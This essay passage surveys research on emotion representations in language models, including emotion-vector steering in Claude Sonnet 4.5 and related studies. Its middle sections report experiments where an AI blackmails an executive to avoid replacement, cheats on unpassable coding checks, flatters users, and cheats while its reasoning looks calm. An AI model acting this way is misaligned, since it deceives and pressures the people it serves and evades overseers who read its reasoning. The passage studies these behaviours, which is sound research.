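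With a friend, however, we have good reason to trust the appearance of emotion. She probably has the same emotional machinery as we do, so when she looks sorry, she probably feels something like our own remorse, which will influence what she does next. A robot could look just as sorry because its makers found that customers liked it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin, who worked on Sony's robot dog AIBO, sees a use for artificial emotions in long-term relationships between people and robots, but warns that they are meant to encourage people to become attached to machines. Someone who trusted such a robot to care for her mother would need to know whether anything behind its concerned expression would make it continue to care for her. She could not learn this from its face, but engineers can examine a machine's inner workings far more closely than anyone can examine a friend's brain.

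## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and pride (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). Nobody designed these patterns into the model. When the researchers strengthened or weakened them, the model behaved differently.

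A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. What people write and do depends on what they feel. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that keeps track of emotions will predict better. Then, in post-training, developers train the model to play a character, the assistant that users talk to. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fall back on what it has learned about people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect how he plays the part. If this is right, the model learned its emotion concepts from human writing, whereas Hibbard wanted engineers to build an emotional reward by hand.

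### From stories to emotion vectors

As a language model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "desperate" to "brooding":

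1. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. This comes to 171 × 100 × 12 = 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
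3. They averaged these results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared when the model read emotionally neutral conversations.

The third step is

v(e) = h(e) − h

where h(e) is the average activity for stories about emotion e, and h is the average across all the emotions. Suppose there were only two emotions and the activity consisted of two numbers. If the happy stories averaged (5, 8) and the sad ones (1, 8), the overall average would be (3, 8), so the vector for happiness would be (2, 0) and the one for sadness (−2, 0). The 8, which might only reflect that both sets of texts are stories, cancels out.

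### Whether the vectors track meaning

A vector extracted like this might respond only to words that often appear near "afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues first ran the vectors over a large collection of other documents and confirmed that each was highly active on passages about the right emotion. They then varied the dose in a message from a user who says he feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which can kill, than when it was 1,000, though the user sounded just as cheerful. The difference appeared mainly in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. This looks like an appraisal, since the activity depended on what the dose meant for the user.

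The vectors differed most along a dimension that ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotion words that people had rated in an earlier study, this dimension correlated at 0.81 with the human ratings of valence. The second dimension accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Valence and arousal are also the two dimensions that best predict which emotions share a word across human languages.

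Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and they suspect a much simpler program might show the same structure using only the emotion words. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B before any post-training, so the model had not been trained to act as an assistant. The first dimension correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed numbers the model stores for each token before processing any context, so a good part of the valence comes from the meanings of individual words. Arousal was less stable, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

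*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) found similar results in two small open models. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in one and 0.83 in the other. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.45, and it fell to 0.21 or less when a different model had written the stories. Representations of valence therefore seem to be common in language models. But a model could represent which emotions are pleasant without using that information to evaluate anything.

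### Valence and the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors influence the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

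The researchers then steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations as it ran. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the ratings work as they do in chess, and the model had previously chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 emotions, the vectors most closely correlated with preference also changed it most when added.

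This is close to what Sotala proposed for humans. The researchers attached an emotional gloss to the idea of an activity, which made the idea more or less appealing to the model. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the model never had to give anything up for an activity it preferred.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in tests of misconduct. In one, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised too readily that this was a test and never blackmailed the executive. The steering strength was 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

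| Change to the model's activity | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |

Valence alone can't explain these results, because strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A small increase in anger led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over the executive. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, with the model expressing few moral reservations and arguing that its actions were ethical. The effect depends on which unpleasant emotion is involved, as Sznycer's distinction between guilt and shame would suggest.

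In another test, the model had to write programs that would pass a set of checks, but no program that did the job properly could pass them all. The model could report this or cheat, for instance by writing a program that passed the checks without doing the job properly. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers greatly weakened "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they greatly strengthened it. The rate fell from about 65% when they greatly weakened "calm" to about 10% when they greatly strengthened it.

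When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model's written reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model could cheat just as readily while its reasoning looked composed, so someone who read only the text would have missed the vector's influence. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for spikes as an early warning. It also cautions that a model trained not to express negative emotions might learn to hide them.

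Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, while weakening these vectors made it harsher. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters. The model politely disagreed without steering, but called his ability a gift when "loving" was strengthened.

These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than most studies of human emotion, because the researchers could change the activity directly without changing the situation. But Strohminger's objection to the disgust experiments still applies, because an added vector could disrupt a decision that it normally has little to do with. Sofroniew and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that, without any steering, the versions of the blackmail test that produced the most blackmail also produced more "desperate" activity. They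 acknowledge that many other things must contribute to such behaviour. Blackmail and cheating are also moral conduct rather than moral judgement, and a model might do either while judging it to be wrong.

### Emotion circuits in smaller models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, had already looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional language. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using 480 descriptions of everyday events with good, bad or neutral outcomes. They told the model to reply to each event six times, once each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They separated the emotion from the subject matter by comparing the model's activity across the six replies to the same event.

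Wang and colleagues next ranked the model's neurons, its smallest processing units, and its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the model's activity, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. They then combined the most important neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion. The circuits shared many attention heads but few neurons.

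When the researchers stimulated a circuit without telling the model which emotion to use, it replied in the intended tone 99.65% of the time on new events, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering. They repeated parts of the work on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary steering produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. They suspect that safety training made the model resist negative emotions.

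An AI rater judged the replies by their tone, and the researchers checked its ratings by hand. The circuits could make the model sound angry about good news as reliably as about bad news. They therefore control how the model expresses an emotion, but provide little evidence about how a model decides that an event is bad.

### Whose emotion a vector represents

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people's and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they leave open whether a machine could.

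The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current text and the words about to follow, and do not seem to show a lasting state of the model. When a user writes in a panic, the vectors first reflect the panic, then change just before the reply to match what the assistant is going to say. Vector activity just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the characters' emotions.

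The model has separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. But it uses the same ones whether the speakers are a human and an assistant or two people in a story, and the researchers found none specific to the assistant. They also looked for a signal that stays active while a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. The detector they trained for this did well on their own examples, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content.

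The woman whose brother left their mother stranded may stay angry for an hour after hearing about his crash, whatever else she thinks about. Claude may have no such lingering anger. But it can look back at earlier text, so it could bring up the same emotion again at each step, and its behaviour might then look much like hers. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. They argue that the character's emotions still matter because the model does its work by playing the character.

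The emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the study found concepts of emotions rather than emotions. One of their arguments is that brain activity during fear varies between people and between occasions, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word. But the extraction method averages over 1,200 stories for each emotion, so it would produce one fear vector however much the individual cases varied. The existence of a single vector is therefore poor evidence for either side.

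Goldenberg and Gross's other argument is stronger. They say that Claude's vectors alter what it writes without reorganising how it works. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger is over. Cosmides and Tooby also think that emotions exist to coordinate such changes. Goldenberg and Gross may be right about Claude, but Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what Claude wrote and chose, so their results don't show whether desperation also changes which parts of a problem the model attends to. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a model had emotions if researchers found sustained changes of this kind, even if it had no body or conscious feeling.

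The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more comfortable with Anthropic's use of the word "emotion". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, she points out that we talk about a laptop's memory without assuming the laptop experiences anything when it retrieves a photograph. She thinks "emotion" can have a similar second meaning, although a different word would cause less confusion.

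### Adding an emotion to a story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied moral verdicts directly. They took 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and kept to those on which opinions differ. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each situation twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

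Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in sets of four similar sentences. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They counted how often adding an emotion reversed the ratings in a set, so that the unreasonable claims scored higher than the reasonable ones.

| Rater | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion | Sets reversed (positive / negative) |
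|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people (100 situations) | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Positive emotions usually made an act seem more acceptable and negative ones less so, and the smallest models changed their ratings most. The main exception was remorse, which is unpleasant but made acts seem more acceptable. Excluding remorse changes the average effect of negative emotions on Qwen-3-30B from +0.15 to −0.38. This response to remorse makes sense, since a person who regrets an act seems to know that it was wrong. All four human raters responded to remorse as the models did.

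For the other negative emotions, the four human raters showed no consistent pattern. One rater's average fell by 0.26 when a negative emotion was added, and another's rose by 0.85. Only one rater followed the models' usual pattern of higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that the models do not match human judgement. This may be true of the small models, but four people are too few to establish how humans respond, and GPT-5.1's ratings changed no more on average than the human raters' did.

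The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. The models saw all three versions of a situation together and were told to consider how much the added emotions changed its acceptability, which could have suggested to them that the ratings should differ.

In these stories, the emotion belongs to the person who acts rather than the one who judges. One template makes the emotion a motive by beginning with "Out of" followed by the emotion. Even a perfectly unemotional judge could rate cutting off a daughter's internet access out of compassion differently from doing it out of anger. The experiment therefore differs from the disgust studies, in which the judge was disgusted and the story stayed the same. A closer equivalent would be to strengthen the "disgusted" vector while a model judges an unchanged story.

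### Valence that stays with an option

The card players in Iowa learned to treat some decks as bad, to some extent independently of what they said about the decks. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) looked for something similar in seven open models. Each model read and wrote about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Berg and Kaiser made a valence vector from passages about good and bad states of mind, such as contentment and dread. They applied it only while the model processed one of the zones, then switched it off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

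Steering could affect this choice simply by changing what the model wrote about the zone. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser used descriptions that the model had written without steering, and applied the vector only while it reread them. A language model stores some of its computations on earlier text and uses them again later. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and only these stored computations differed. The measure of preference was

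m = log p(S) − log p(U)

where p(S) and p(U) are the probabilities that the model gives to naming the steered zone and the unsteered one. If steering changes these from 0.45 each to 0.60 and 0.30, m rises from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

In five of the seven models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive, and stronger steering had larger effects. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Here valence is a signal that steers choice, as in Byrnes's account, and nothing in the text indicated it.

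The signal became attached to the zone more than to anyone's experience of it. In three models, steering while a woman called Maya was described visiting a zone changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about a man called Sam, who had never been to either zone. Similarly, people can think of a street as unpleasant without remembering a particular bad evening there.

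Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The model already had the valence direction after learning to predict text, but the direction had little influence on its choices. At that stage the model was a little like the vmPFC patients who knew which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Most of the influence appeared during preference optimisation, when developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one.

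The researchers also gave OLMo tools to apply or remove steering, without telling it what the steering did. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random steering and 4–5% for positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than when the researchers imposed none. In one conversation, it removed negative steering while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Berg and Kaiser think their results leave open whether OLMo had any.

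### Valence without a body or innate drives

Language models have no bodily states, such as a heartbeat or sweating skin, for a somatic marker to bring back. This would rule out valence only if the signal had to come from the body. The evidence from the card game doesn't require a bodily signal, and neither do Sotala's and Byrnes's accounts.

A bigger difference is that language models have no innate drives. In Byrnes's account, people have inborn circuits that produce reward or punishment regardless of what they have been told. A language model instead learns from human writing which things people find good and bad, and developers then decide what to reward. Berg and Kaiser describe research by Han and colleagues in which patterns of activity from rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task lined up with positive and negative emotion concepts. Training rewards may thus use the valence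 a model has already learned from text, but developers can reward something else in the next model.

A child can learn that shoving is bad from seeing a classmate cry. Claude learned it from what people have written, much as a colour-blind boy learns the colour of tomatoes from his family. Claude's training text covers far more than a family could tell a boy, so Claude may seldom encounter a kind of cruelty unlike anything in it, but if it did, it would have no distress of its own to guide its judgement.
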